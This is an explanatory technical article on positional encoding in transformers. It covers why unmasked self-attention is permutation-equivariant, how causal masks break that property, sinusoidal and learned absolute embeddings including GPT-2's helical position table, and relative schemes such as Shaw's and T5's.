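# Token position in transformers: why positional encodings are needed, and how absolute and rotary schemes show up in activations

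## Why self-attention alone cannot see token order

A transformer is a neural network that processes text, images or sound as a sequence of small units called tokens. Self-attention, the operation that moves information between tokens, treats them as an unordered collection, so shuffling the tokens doesn't change the output vector it computes for each one. Transformers therefore need positional encoding, which supplies information about where each token stands in the sequence.

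The transformer was developed for machine translation. Earlier recurrent networks read a sentence one token at a time, so order was part of the computation. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) dropped recurrence so that a computer could process all tokens in parallel, but this left the model with no built-in way to represent order. They therefore had to "inject some information about the relative or absolute position" of the tokens, which they did by adding a position-dependent vector to each token's input.

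The word "position" can refer to three quantities. The token index, which many papers call absolute position, is a token's place counted from the start of the sequence (0, 1, 2 and so on). The relative offset is the difference between the indices of two tokens. The sequence length is the number of tokens in the whole input. *Position Information in Transformers* (Dufter, Schmitt and Schütze, 2021) illustrates the difference with two sentences, "The cat chased the dog" and "Suddenly, the cat chased the dog". Counting only words, the extra word moves "cat" from index 1 to index 2 and "dog" from index 4 to index 5, and it raises the length from five to six. The offset between "cat" and "dog" stays at three. The meaning also hardly changes, so Dufter and colleagues regard the relative positions as decisive in this case.

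### From text to attention weights

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A lookup table then turns each token into a vector of numbers, its embedding. The table holds one vector per vocabulary entry, so the word "the" gets the same embedding wherever it appears. The embeddings of an n-token input form the rows of a matrix X.

These rows then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network, and each part adds its output to each token's vector. This running sum is called the residual stream. In the original model, it had 512 numbers per token, and the stack had six layers.

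Attention starts by computing three new vectors from each token's current vector, using three learned matrices Wq, Wk and Wv. The query represents what the token looks for in other tokens, the key what it offers to be matched on, and the value what it passes on:

Q = XWq,  K = XWk,  V = XWv

The attention logit for tokens i and j is the dot product of token i's query with token j's key, divided by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026), a mathematical monograph, proves that if the entries of the query and key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. Dividing by √d brings the variance back to 1 for any d.

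Softmax then converts the logits into attention weights. It takes the exponential of every logit in a row and divides each by the row's sum, so that the weights for token i are positive and add up to one. The output for token i is the average of all the value vectors under those weights. In matrix form:

Attn(X) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Here Kᵀ is K with rows and columns exchanged, and softmax works on each row separately. A layer runs several of these computations in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own three matrices. The original model had eight heads per layer. The layer joins the heads' outputs and multiplies the result by one more learned matrix.

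The feed-forward network is a small two-step network that the model applies to each token's vector separately, using the same weights for every token. Layer normalisation, which accompanies both attention and the feed-forward network, shifts and rescales each token's vector using the mean and spread of that vector's own entries. Only attention passes information between tokens, so if the input doesn't already encode their order, order can affect the result only through attention.

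Transformers come in two main kinds, and the difference matters for position. In an encoder, every token may attend to every other token. BERT, which learns by filling in hidden words, is an encoder. In a decoder, a causal mask restricts each token to attending to itself and the tokens before it. The GPT models and most other text generators are decoders, because a model learning to predict the next token must not have access to that token. The original transformer, a translation model, had both an encoder, which processed the source sentence, and a decoder, which wrote the translation while also attending to the encoder's output.

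Researchers studying position often use a probe, a separate small model trained to predict some quantity, such as the token index, from a larger model's internal vectors (its activations). Training the probe does not change the larger model's weights.

### The proof

Two words need separating first. Let P be a permutation matrix, a square matrix of zeros and ones with exactly one 1 in each row and each column. Multiplying X by P from the left reorders the rows of X, that is, the tokens. A function f is permutation-equivariant if

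f(PX) = P f(X)

so that reordering the inputs reorders the outputs in the same way and changes nothing else. It is permutation-invariant if f(PX) = f(X), so that reordering the inputs has no effect at all. Self-attention without a mask is equivariant: it gives one output per token, and the outputs move when the tokens move. The literature often uses the other word. Dufter and colleagues describe the transformer as invariant to reordering, though the formula they derive is the one for equivariance. In *Permutation Equivariance*, a web page about a later proof of the property, its author recalls that the group behind that proof also began by saying "invariance".

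The proof tracks P through the computation. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* gives it line by line. Replace X by PX. The queries, keys and values are rows of X times fixed matrices, so they reorder too and become PQ, PK and PV. The matrix of query-key products becomes

(PQ)(PK)ᵀ = P QKᵀ Pᵀ

The P on the left reorders the rows, and the Pᵀ on the right reorders the columns in the same way. The entry that paired "dog" with "man" still pairs them, and only its cell in the table changes.

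Next comes softmax, the one step where something could go wrong, since it is not linear. Each row still contains the same numbers as before, in a different order. Their exponentials have the same sum, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Each number therefore turns into the same weight as before, in its new cell. With A for the original matrix of weights, the new one is PAPᵀ. The last step multiplies by the reordered values:

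(PAPᵀ)(PV) = PA(PᵀP)V = P(AV) = P Attn(X)

The product PᵀP drops out because applying a permutation and then reversing it changes nothing, which completes the argument for one head. The same holds for several heads, since each reorders its output in the same way and the matrix that combines them acts on each row separately.

Stacking layers does not remove self-attention's permutation equivariance. The feed-forward network and layer normalisation act on each row separately with the same weights, so shuffling the rows before them gives the same result as shuffling the rows after. The residual addition is also equivariant, since PX + P Attn(X) = P(X + Attn(X)). If f and g are both equivariant, so is their composition, because g(f(PX)) = g(P f(X)) = P g(f(X)). By induction, a stack of any depth is equivariant whatever its weights, so training cannot remove the property.

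Many applications need a single answer for the whole input, such as whether a film review is positive. A common method is to average the final vectors of all tokens. An average does not depend on the order of its terms, so equivariance becomes invariance, and every ordering of the same words gets the same answer. BERT-style classifiers instead use the final vector of one special token. That vector also stays the same when the other tokens are reordered, so the answer does not change.

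Ignoring order is what a designer wants for some data, such as a cloud of points in space, which has no first element. *Machine Learning* (2025), a lecture note, starts from two requirements: a layer should accept inputs of any size, and reordering its inputs should reorder its outputs in the same way. It builds attention to meet these requirements, and only then adds positional vectors for inputs that are sequences, such as sentences.

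### Three tokens by hand

Suppose the sentence "dog bites man" has the two-dimensional word embeddings dog = (1, 0), bites = (0, 1) and man = (1, 1). Wq, Wk and Wv are all the identity matrix, so every query, key and value equals its word's embedding. The dot product of "dog" with itself is 1, with "bites" is 0, and with "man" is 1. The dot product of "man" with itself is 2. Dividing by √2 turns 1 into 0.707 and 2 into 1.414. The exponentials of 0, 0.707 and 1.414 are 1, 2.028 and 4.113.

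For "dog" the three exponentials are 2.028, 1 and 2.028, with a sum of 5.056, and the weights are 0.401, 0.198 and 0.401. Its output is

0.401 × (1, 0) + 0.198 × (0, 1) + 0.401 × (1, 1) = (0.802, 0.599)

Repeating the calculation for the other two tokens completes the table. Each row holds one token's weights for the three tokens in the sentence.

| "dog bites man" | to dog | to bites | to man | Output |
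|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.401 | 0.198 | 0.401 | (0.802, 0.599) |
| bites | 0.198 | 0.401 | 0.401 | (0.599, 0.802) |
| man | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.503 | (0.752, 0.752) |

Now swap the first and last words and compute everything again.

| "man bites dog" | to man | to bites | to dog | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 0.503 | 0.248 | 0.248 | (0.752, 0.752) |
| bites | 0.401 | 0.401 | 0.198 | (0.599, 0.802) |
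| dog | 0.401 | 0.198 | 0.401 | (0.802, 0.599) |

The rows and columns are in a different order, but the numbers for each word are the same. "Dog" has the output (0.802, 0.599) whether the dog bites or is bitten. The average of the three outputs is (0.718, 0.718) for both sentences, so a classifier that uses only the average cannot tell them apart.

Repeating this in code may give results that differ in the last decimal places, because computers round as they add, so a sum depends slightly on the order of its terms. An answer in the PyTorch forum thread *Multi-Head Self Attention in Transformer is permutation-invariant or equivariant* recommends comparing results with a tolerance of one millionth instead of testing for exact equality.

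Xu, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Permutation Equivariance of Transformers and Its Applications*, tested equivariance at full scale on a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. After the model added its positional vectors, they shuffled the patch vectors, ran them through the stack of layers, and restored the order before the final classifier. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, was 97.65% both with and without the shuffle. A second model, which labels every pixel of an image, also scored the same on all three of its measures. Because each patch kept its positional information when shuffled, the experiment confirms that the layers are equivariant but does not measure how well a vision model performs without that information.

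They also proved that the gradients, which drive learning, are the same under this procedure. A vision transformer they trained with the shuffle reached 97.73%, compared with 97.75% without it.

### Two copies of a word

A stronger consequence follows almost for free. Suppose the same word occurs twice in a sentence, at indices i and j, and let P be the permutation that swaps those two places. The two rows of X are identical, so the swap leaves X as it was: PX = X. For any equivariant f this gives

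f(X) = f(PX) = P f(X)

and a matrix that stays the same when rows i and j change places must have equal rows i and j. Both copies of the word get the same output vector, in every layer, however deep the model and whatever it has learned.

In the toy model, both "dog" tokens in "dog bites dog" give weight 0.401 to each "dog" and 0.198 to "bites", so both end up at (0.802, 0.198). The activations therefore don't distinguish the dog that bites from the dog that is bitten. In "the cat chases the dog", the two occurrences of "the" also share one vector, so no later layer can attach one to the cat and the other to the dog. A probe cannot assign the right index to both copies either, because it must return the same prediction for identical vectors.

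The problem is worse for a model like BERT, which learns by replacing some words with a special mask token (unrelated to the causal mask) and predicting the original words. All mask tokens have the same embedding, so an encoder without positional information must make the same prediction for two masked words in a sentence. In the experiments on models without positional encodings, encoders trained this way do fail.

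The output of an unmasked self-attention layer may not even depend on sequence length. In "dog bites man dog bites man", each token attends to two copies of every word, so the numerator and denominator of its weighted average both double, and every "dog" gets the same output as in the three-word sentence. The output depends on the proportions of the different tokens, not on how many there are. A token that occurs exactly once can provide some information about length. Many models place a special BOS ("beginning of sequence") token at index 0 of every input, and its share of the attention can shrink as the number of other tokens grows. That share still carries no information about which of the other tokens comes first.

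*On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (Cirrincione, 2026) states as a theorem that a transformer with no positional signal cannot solve any task whose expected loss changes when the words change order. An order-blind model must give "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" the same overall answer, so if the right answers differ, it gets at least one wrong. It can still do better than chance by favouring the more common order, and many collections of words make sense in only one order.

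Translation scores give an idea of how well that kind of guesswork works. In *Transformer Dissection*, Tsai, Bai and colleagues (2019) trained German-to-English models with and without positional information and scored them with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale up to 100. Their best variant scored 34.71. With no positional information anywhere, the score fell to 14.47. The decoder then received the source sentence as a bag of words, though it evidently still recovered something from it. Removing positional information only from the decoder's own self-attention, which has a causal mask, barely changed the score (34.49), so almost all of the loss came from the parts that the proof covers.

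### The machine-checked version

The proof is short enough to check by eye, and a computer has also checked it. Lean is a programming language for mathematics in which a small core program verifies every step of a proof. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for defining neural networks in Lean, so that a mathematical statement about a network and the program that runs the network can use the same definition. Its library contains the theorem under the title *Permutation Equivariance of Self-Attention (No Positional Encoding)*.

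The formal proof follows the same steps as the one above, with an extra step for softmax. TorchLean represents a table of numbers as a function from row numbers to rows, so shuffling the tokens relabels the row numbers. Practical softmax code subtracts a constant from all the logits before taking exponentials to prevent overflow, and a proof about that code would have to track how the constant is chosen. In exact arithmetic the constant cancels, so the formal proof first shows that the practical formula equals the plain one, then uses the plain one. Lemmas on matrix products and transposes follow, and the main theorem combines these results.

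The formal version is useful mainly because it makes every assumption explicit, since nobody seriously doubted the result. In TorchLean's *Attention (spec layer)*, which holds the underlying definitions, the self-attention function takes the input, four weight matrices and a guarantee that the input is not empty, but no mask. The theorem covers only that function, in exact arithmetic. Extending it to a stack of layers relies on the induction given earlier.

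### Where a causal mask breaks the proof

Causal attention adds a mask M to the logits just before softmax. The entry of M in row i and column j is 0 if j ≤ i and −∞ if j > i, so the logits for permitted pairs stay the same and the others become −∞. Since the exponential of −∞ is zero, each token gives no weight to the tokens after it.

With the mask M added, the queries, keys and values reorder as before, and the query-key products again become PQKᵀPᵀ. But the mask's entries depend on row and column numbers, not on the tokens in those positions, so the model still adds M after the shuffle. The next step of the proof, the softmax, requires it to add PMPᵀ, the mask reordered along with the tokens. PMPᵀ equals M only if the permutation preserves the order of every pair of tokens, and only the identity permutation does that. For every other permutation, the softmax step fails, so the cancellation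 that followed it no longer applies.

In the three-word example with a causal mask, the first word can attend only to itself, so its output is its own embedding. The second word's output is an average over the first two words, and the third word's output is an average over all three.

| Output with a causal mask | "dog bites man" | "man bites dog" |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0) | (0.802, 0.599) |
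| bites | (0.330, 0.670) | (0.500, 1.000) |
| man | (0.752, 0.752) | (1, 1) |

Each of the three words now has different outputs in the two sentences. Repeated words also no longer always get the same output. In "dog bites dog", the first dog stays at (1, 0), while the second attends to the whole sentence and gets (0.802, 0.198) as before.

Tsai and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that earlier statements about order had ignored the mask. A permutation can bring a hidden token into view, which changes the output. The supplement to *Permutation Equivariance of Transformers and Its Applications* also acknowledges that masked attention hardly preserves a shuffle of tokens. Other masks tied to fixed positions can cause the same problem. Xu and colleagues could not use the standard BERT software for their token-shuffling test because its padding mask, which blocks attention to filler tokens at the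 end of short inputs, did not preserve a shuffle, so they used a small two-layer BERT instead. Cirrincione's theorem is stated for any transformer with no positional signal, but its proof does not include a mask. The theorem holds for encoders, but for a causal decoder the proof fails at the softmax. Researchers have had to use other methods to settle whether such a decoder can work out the order of its tokens from the mask alone.

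## Adding position to the input: absolute embeddings

The proof that unmasked self-attention ignores order assumes that each row of the input depends only on the token, not on its position. Adding a position-dependent vector to each row makes that assumption false. A model with absolute positional embeddings has one vector pᵢ for each position i. It adds pᵢ to the embedding wᵢ of the token at that position, and the first layer receives the sum wᵢ + pᵢ.

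The layers remain permutation-equivariant, but swapping two words now changes the input vectors as well as their order. "Dog" enters as dog + p₀ in "dog bites man" and as dog + p₂ in "man bites dog". Two copies of the same word in one sentence also start with different vectors, so the layers can give them different outputs.

### Sines and cosines

Vaswani and colleagues computed the position vectors from a fixed formula, which fills each vector two entries at a time. Write D for the number of entries (512 in the original transformer) and number the pairs m = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Pair m has the frequency ωₘ = 1/10000^(2m/D), and at token index i its two entries are

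sin(ωₘ i),  cos(ωₘ i)

As i grows, each pair moves around a circle at a constant speed. In the original model, the fastest pair completes a turn every 2π (about 6.3) tokens and the slowest every 60,000 or so.

For D = 4, there are two pairs, with frequencies 1 and 1/100, so pᵢ = (sin i, cos i, sin 0.01i, cos 0.01i), where the angles are in radians.

| Token index i | sin i | cos i | sin 0.01i | cos 0.01i |
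|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 0.540 | 0.010 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.909 | −0.416 | 0.020 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 0.141 | −0.990 | 0.030 | 1.000 |
| 44 | 0.018 | 1.000 | 0.426 | 0.905 |

The fast pair separates neighbours, but after 44 tokens it has made almost exactly seven turns and is nearly back where it started. The slow pair hardly changes between neighbours, but it distinguishes index 44 from index 0.

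Moving k places along the sequence rotates each pair. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* proves this with the angle-addition formulas from trigonometry:

sin(ω(i + k)) = sin(ωi) cos(ωk) + cos(ωi) sin(ωk)
cos(ω(i + k)) = cos(ωi) cos(ωk) − sin(ωi) sin(ωk)

The new pair is a linear combination of the old pair, with coefficients built from cos(ωk) and sin(ωk), which depend on k but not on i. In the table, going from index 1 to index 3 means k = 2, with cos 2 = −0.416 and sin 2 = 0.909. The first entry becomes 0.841 × (−0.416) + 0.540 × 0.909 = 0.141, which matches the row for index 3. The same coefficients convert the pair at index 500 to the pair at index 502.

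Vaswani and colleagues chose the formula because they expected this property to make it easy for a model to attend by relative offset. A simple head that does so has a Wk that leaves the position vectors unchanged and a Wq that turns every pair back by the angle for k places. The query at index i then equals the position vector for index i − k, and its dot product with that vector is larger than with any other position vector. The same two matrices therefore make every token attend k places back. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026), a theoretical study, treats these rotations as a symmetry, which restricts the weights to matrices that commute with them. The head above meets that condition because rotations in the same plane commute.

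The dot product of two position vectors depends only on their offset. Each pair contributes sin a sin b + cos a cos b, which equals cos(a − b), so the index i cancels:

pᵢ · pᵢ₊ₖ = Σ cos(ωₘ k), summed over all pairs m

In four dimensions this is cos k + cos 0.01k. It is 2 for k = 0, 1.540 for k = 1, 0.584 for k = 2 and 0.010 for k = 3, but it rises back to 1.958 at k = 6, when the fast pair has nearly completed a turn. With more pairs the similarity tends to fall with distance, though it still oscillates. At k = 0 it equals D/2, so every position vector has the same length, √(D/2).

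Since cos(−x) = cos x, the dot product is the same for a token three places ahead as for one three places behind. In *TENER*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2019) considered this a defect for named entity recognition, the task of finding the names of people, places and organisations in text, because the words before "Inc." are probably a company's name and those after it usually aren't. They also noted that attention never uses the plain dot product, because the matrices Wq and Wk come between the two vectors. When they inserted random matrices, the regular dependence on distance disappeared. This shows that the architecture doesn't guarantee sensitivity to distance, but a trained model's matrices aren't random. The matrices of the head that looks k places back make it sensitive to both distance and direction.

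### Learned tables

The alternative is to store the position vectors in a table and let training adjust them along with the other weights. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, works this way. The table in its smallest version has 1,024 rows of 768 numbers, one row for each token index from 0 to 1,023. *Giving LLMs too much RoPE* (Luo and Love, 2025) lists BERT, GPT-1, OPT and Galactica as other models with learned tables.

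Sinusoids and a learned table performed almost equally well in the original translation experiments, where Vaswani and colleagues measured BLEU scores of 25.8 and 25.7 respectively. They kept the sinusoids because the formula might let a model handle longer sequences than those in its training data. A learned table has no row for positions past its end, so GPT-2, whose table has 1,024 rows, cannot accept a 1,025th token. The sinusoidal formula gives a vector for any position, but the model has not been trained on the vectors for positions beyond its training length.

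Each row of a learned table also depends on the training data at that index. BERT's developers first trained it on inputs of 128 tokens and then extended them to 512. In *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?* (2020), Wang and Chen compared BERT's rows with one another and found a clear break at index 128, where the rows added in the second stage begin. Such a break cannot occur when the formula generates the rows.

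Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022), in *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings*, make the more basic objection that relative rather than absolute position matters in natural language. Before training, a learned table has no built-in relation between rows 10 and 11 that also holds between rows 700 and 701. For "one place back" to mean the same thing throughout the input, the model has to learn in training the regularity that sinusoids have by construction.

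Cirrincione proves that, under certain conditions, any embedding table that minimises the loss has a different vector for every index. One condition is that swapping two positions makes predictions worse, and another is that different indices tend to hold different words. The second is plausible for single sentences, where the opening word is often "the". It is much less plausible for long documents cut into windows at arbitrary points, since indices 400 and 401 then hold almost the same mixture of words. The theorem also assumes that the rest of the network is fixed, and it applies only to the best possible table, which ordinary training may not find.

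Cirrincione also gives a theoretical reason for using sinusoids. Suppose the distance between two position vectors should match the difference between the mixtures of words at those positions. If the mixture changes smoothly along the sequence, sinusoids come close to the best match. But on Cirrincione's own synthetic corpus, an encoding confined to three dimensions reduced the mismatch by 99.8% compared with sinusoids. Cirrincione also warns that a closer match doesn't necessarily make a model more accurate, so this is at most a partial explanation of why sinusoids work.

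### Four terms in one attention score

Adding the two vectors mixes position and content before attention begins. Multiplying out the attention logit shows what happens to the mixture. With M = WqWkᵀ, the logit between tokens i and j in the first layer, before the division by √d, is

(wᵢ + pᵢ) M (wⱼ + pⱼ)ᵀ = wᵢMwⱼᵀ + wᵢMpⱼᵀ + pᵢMwⱼᵀ + pᵢMpⱼᵀ

| Term | Depends on | Example of what it can express |
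|---|---|---|
| wᵢMwⱼᵀ | both words | "it" attends to nouns, wherever they stand |
| wᵢMpⱼᵀ | the attending word and the other token's index | a verb attends to the start of the input, whatever word is there |
| pᵢMwⱼᵀ | the attending token's index and the other word | tokens late in the input attend to full stops |
| pᵢMpⱼᵀ | both indices | every token attends to the one before it |

Without positional embeddings, the attention score has only the word-to-word term. Softmax takes exponentials, which turn sums into products, so the position-to-position term multiplies each content-based weight by a factor that depends only on the two tokens' positions. A head can therefore combine "attend to nouns" with "attend to nearby tokens" to favour nearby nouns.

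No term in the expansion contains the attending word together with both indices, so a single first-layer head cannot make its preferred offset depend on the word. For example, it cannot make adjectives attend one place ahead and verbs two places back. A model can use separate heads for this, or do it in later layers, where each token's vector is no longer a plain sum of a word and a position. GPT-2 also normalises each sum before attention, which rescales all four terms.

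Ke, He and Liu (2020), in *Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training*, derived this expansion to criticise it. They argued that words and positions are too different to share the matrices Wq and Wk. They also saw little reason for the two mixed terms, since a word can appear at almost any index in BERT's training inputs. When they plotted all four terms for a trained BERT on a batch of sentences, the mixed terms looked uniform across positions. Adding the same amount to every logit in a row doesn't change the softmax output, so perfectly uniform terms would have no effect on attention.

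Their alternative keeps position out of the input. It computes the position-to-position term with its own two matrices and drops the mixed terms. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, a BERT-sized model with this design averaged 84.47, compared with 82.96 for the standard one after the same number of training steps. More than half of the gain came from one task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, where the score rose from 55.19 to 63.09. The new design also changed how the special classification token attends to other positions, so the gain may not come entirely from separating words from positions.

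Sharing matrices is less of a problem if the position vectors and token embeddings point in different directions. If they occupy perpendicular subspaces, adding them loses no information, because a matrix can extract either one and ignore the other. The sum then works much like concatenating the two vectors. Only measurement can show whether a model with a learned table arranges its vectors this way, and researchers have examined GPT-2 most closely.

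### What GPT-2 learned

Wang and Chen tested how well a linear regression could recover the token index from a row of the table. They fitted the regression to some of the first 512 rows and measured its error on the rest, repeating this so that each row served as a test case. The table below gives this error and the error rate of a classifier that had to decide which of two rows came later.

| Position vectors | Mean absolute error (tokens) | Wrong order |
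|---|---|---|
| Sinusoids | 0.0 | 5.08% |
| GPT-2 | 1.03 | 1.56% |
| RoBERTa | 6.06 | 7.23% |
| BERT | 34.14 | 19.72% |

RoBERTa is a version of BERT with a revised training procedure. Wang and Chen's conclusion that the two encoders had not learned absolute position is too strong. Always guessing the middle index would give an average error of 128 tokens, so even BERT's rows contain a good deal of information about their index. The gap between GPT-2 and the encoders is still large. Wang and Chen suggest that an encoder only needs to know roughly which tokens are close, because it can fill in a hidden word from its immediate neighbours on both sides. A decoder can use only the earlier tokens.

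They also compared rows by cosine similarity, which is the dot product after scaling both vectors to length one. In BERT, nearby rows were similar, but there was no clear pattern at longer distances. In GPT-2, the similarity rose and fell periodically with distance, as it does for sinusoidal embeddings, although the model's design doesn't include sinusoids.

*GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix* (Yedidia, 2023) explains the periodic pattern using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. In the smallest GPT-2, three directions out of 768 capture about 90% of the variance between rows. Plotted in those three dimensions, the rows form a helix, with two coordinates going round in a circle while the third moves steadily along the axis. Rows one full turn apart sit at the same point on the circle, which is why similarity rises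 and falls periodically. The circular motion also explains the earlier observation that single columns of the table look roughly like sine waves when plotted against the index.

The first and last rows of the table don't fit the curve. Yedidia left row 0 out of his plots because it is always an outlier. In his set-up, index 0 holds a marker that GPT-2 users commonly put in front of a prompt. He had no explanation for the last row, 1,023. The early part of the helix also looks frayed. Removing the first 100 rows got rid of the fraying, and three dimensions then captured noticeably more of the variance. The model evidently spaces its first positions further apart and uses some extra directions for them.

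The lengths of the rows level off at about the same position. Gibson (2025), in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere*, plotted them for the small, medium and large models and found only moderate variation after roughly the first 100 positions. Beyond that, the rows lie at a similar distance from the origin, while sinusoidal vectors all lie at exactly the same distance.

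Token embeddings lie mostly outside the positional subspace. Yedidia projected both kinds of vector onto the three main positional directions and found that the token embeddings had only small components along them. Gibson reports that the highest cosine similarity between any token embedding and any position vector is 0.15, an angle of about 81 degrees, and that it occurs for an anomalous "glitch" token. Some of this separation is expected by chance, because two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04. The projection result is therefore more informative. It means that GPT-2's first layer can extract position and content separately, despite the shared matrices that Ke and colleagues objected to.

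The helix also appears in the layers after the position table. In *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) ran GPT-2 on passages from old books and found helical structure across six principal components of the intermediate layers' activations. They also found very long activation vectors at index 0. LLaMA showed the same spike in length even though it has no position table, so an unusual first row in the table isn't needed to produce the spike.

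### Why a helix?

Commenters on Yedidia's post suggested several explanations for the helix. One was that a helix makes it easy to look back a fixed number of tokens. Moving k places along a helix is always the same rotation plus the same shift along the axis, so one pair of query and key matrices could work at every position. Yedidia asked why a straight line wouldn't work just as well, since moving k places along a line is also the same shift everywhere.

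If the position vectors were evenly spaced on a line, the position-to-position term in the attention logit would be a linear function of j for a given i, with no peak between the two ends. A head could use this term to favour recent tokens, but not to give the previous token more weight than both the current token and the one two places back. On a circle, the term is a cosine and can peak at j = i − 1, but indices a full turn apart get the same vector. A helix separates them along its axis. This rules out the line, but other curves would also work, such as a parabola with coordinates i and i², which can produce a peak at any chosen offset.

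Layer normalisation could explain the preference for a compact curve. GPT-2 applies it before attention, and it rescales every vector to about the same length. Position embeddings on a single ray from the origin would differ only in length, so rescaling would make them identical. The model adds a token embedding first, which prevents a complete collapse, but the further a position embedding lies from the origin, the more it outweighs the token embedding. One commenter reasoned that position embeddings have to stay near the origin but also stay apart from one another, and that a long curve can only do both by coiling up.

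Gibson adds a reason for the rows to have equal lengths. Normalisation divides the whole sum wᵢ + pᵢ by its length, so the scale of the word's contribution depends on the position vector. If wᵢ and pᵢ are perpendicular and every position vector has length C, the sum has length √(|wᵢ|² + C²), so a given word enters attention at the same strength at every position. The strength of the positional part still varies with the length of the word vector.

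These explanations are conjectures. Neither the comments nor Gibson's post reports a test of them, such as training a GPT-2 without layer normalisation and checking whether the helix still forms. *The Double Helix inside the NLP Transformer* (2023) shows that a helix can form without a learned table. The model in that study received fixed sinusoids across all 128 of its dimensions, and the positional information remaining in the encoder's output formed a clean helix in three dominant dimensions. The tendency towards a compact helix may therefore come from the layers as much as from the table.

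A more mathematical proposal is based on symmetry. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) studied word embeddings for things like months and years. How often two months appear together in text depends mainly on the interval between them, and they proved that this makes the embeddings vary as sine waves along their principal components, so the months form a circle. *Inducing Fourier Geometry* (2026), which applies the idea to data about stars, explains that if similarity depends only on the offset, the matrix of all pairwise similarities is constant along its diagonals, and its eigenvectors are approximately sine waves. If training pushes GPT-2's position embeddings towards similarities that depend only on the offset, they should also have sinusoidal components.

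This is only an analogy, because neither work deals with position tables, and it explains only part of the helix's shape. In the statistics that Karkada and colleagues measured, where association fades with distance, the slowest waves have the most variance. A helix with several turns needs a faster wave to be among the strongest. The symmetry can explain why the components are sinusoidal, but not why GPT-2's helix has that frequency.

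Results from other models make a universal explanation even harder. Yedidia examined nine GPT-2 models, four from OpenAI and five trained at Stanford on a different dataset. Eight had a clear helix, though the Stanford ones were shakier and had more turns. The table in GPT-2 XL, the largest OpenAI model, was only slightly helix-like. But Luo and Love found strong oscillations in the similarities between rows at every GPT-2 size, so the XL table may be periodic without fitting neatly into three dimensions.

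Luo and Love found no consistent pattern in other families. The 350-million-parameter OPT model resembles GPT-2, but the 125-million-parameter version and the larger ones lack the periodic structure. Of the three Galactica models they examined, the two smaller ones are periodic, while in the 6.7-billion-parameter model similarity comes closer to a simple decline with distance. Architecture alone doesn't determine the pattern either. Versions of the smallest GPT-2 trained on neuroscience articles showed only a weak decline in similarity over about 450 tokens, followed by a dip below zero, whether the training text ran forwards, backwards or in scrambled order.

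Luo and Love leave open whether the oscillations help a model or are an artefact of training. Some models lack them, which is evidence that a transformer doesn't need a helix to use position. If looking back a fixed number of tokens or handling layer normalisation were enough to produce a helix, the larger OPT models should have one too, but they don't.

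## Putting position into the attention score: relative and rotary schemes

An absolute embedding marks each token with its index, and the model has to compute offsets from products of position vectors. A relative scheme puts the offset directly into the attention logit. The logit for tokens i and j then depends on their content and on j − i, so moving both tokens by the same distance doesn't change the logit. Earlier relative schemes add a term to the logit. Rotary positional embedding (RoPE), now the most common scheme, instead rotates the query and the key before their dot product.

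In the formulas below, qᵢ is the query of token i, and kⱼ and vⱼ are the key and value of token j.

### A vector for each offset

Two authors of the original transformer helped to design the first of these schemes. Shaw, Uszkoreit and Vaswani (2018), in *Self-Attention with Relative Position Representations*, removed the position vectors from the input and gave the model two learned tables with one vector per offset. The model adds a vector a from the first table to the key and a vector b from the second to the value:

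r = max(−c, min(c, j − i))
logit(i, j) = qᵢ · (kⱼ + aᵣ) / √d
output(i) = Σ αᵢⱼ (vⱼ + bᵣ), summed over all tokens j

Here αᵢⱼ is the attention weight. The first line clips the offset, so all tokens more than c places away in one direction share a vector. With c = 16, the value in their smaller model, each table has 33 rows.

The logit expands into the usual content term qᵢ · kⱼ plus a second term, qᵢ · aᵣ, which combines the attending token's content with the offset. A single first-layer head's preferred offset can therefore depend on the attending token, which isn't possible with absolute embeddings.

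When Shaw and colleagues replaced sinusoids with this scheme in translation models, the English-to-German BLEU score rose from 26.5 to 26.8 in the smaller model and from 27.9 to 29.2 in the larger one. The English-to-French gains were 0.5 and 0.3, respectively. Adding sinusoids to the relative vectors brought no further gain.

The model needed little detail about distance. At c = 0, every offset shares one vector, so the vectors carry no positional information, and BLEU on a development set was 12.5. At c = 1, the model can distinguish only "before", "here" and "after", but BLEU rose to 25.5. From c = 2 to c = 256, it stayed between 25.8 and 25.9. One likely reason is that stacked layers can pass information over a longer, exactly known distance if each layer can pick out the neighbouring token.

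Removing the vectors from the values left the score at 25.8, while removing them from the keys lowered it to 25.3. Translation therefore works well when position affects only the attention weights, and later schemes mostly leave the values unchanged.

### A single number for each offset

The T5 model, which Google trained to treat every language task as turning one text into another, reduces the vector to a single number. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, add a learned bias straight to the logit:

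logit(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ + b(bucket of j − i)

Each head learns 32 biases, one per bucket, and all layers share them. The buckets widen logarithmically with distance up to an offset of 128, and all larger offsets share one bucket. A single layer therefore can't distinguish between distances beyond 128 tokens, although later layers can combine local information to cover longer spans.

After softmax, a bias of 2 multiplies a token's attention weight by about 7.4 relative to a token with a bias of 0, whatever the two tokens are. Using a bias is simpler than Shaw's scheme but less flexible, because the preferred offset no longer depends on the query's content.

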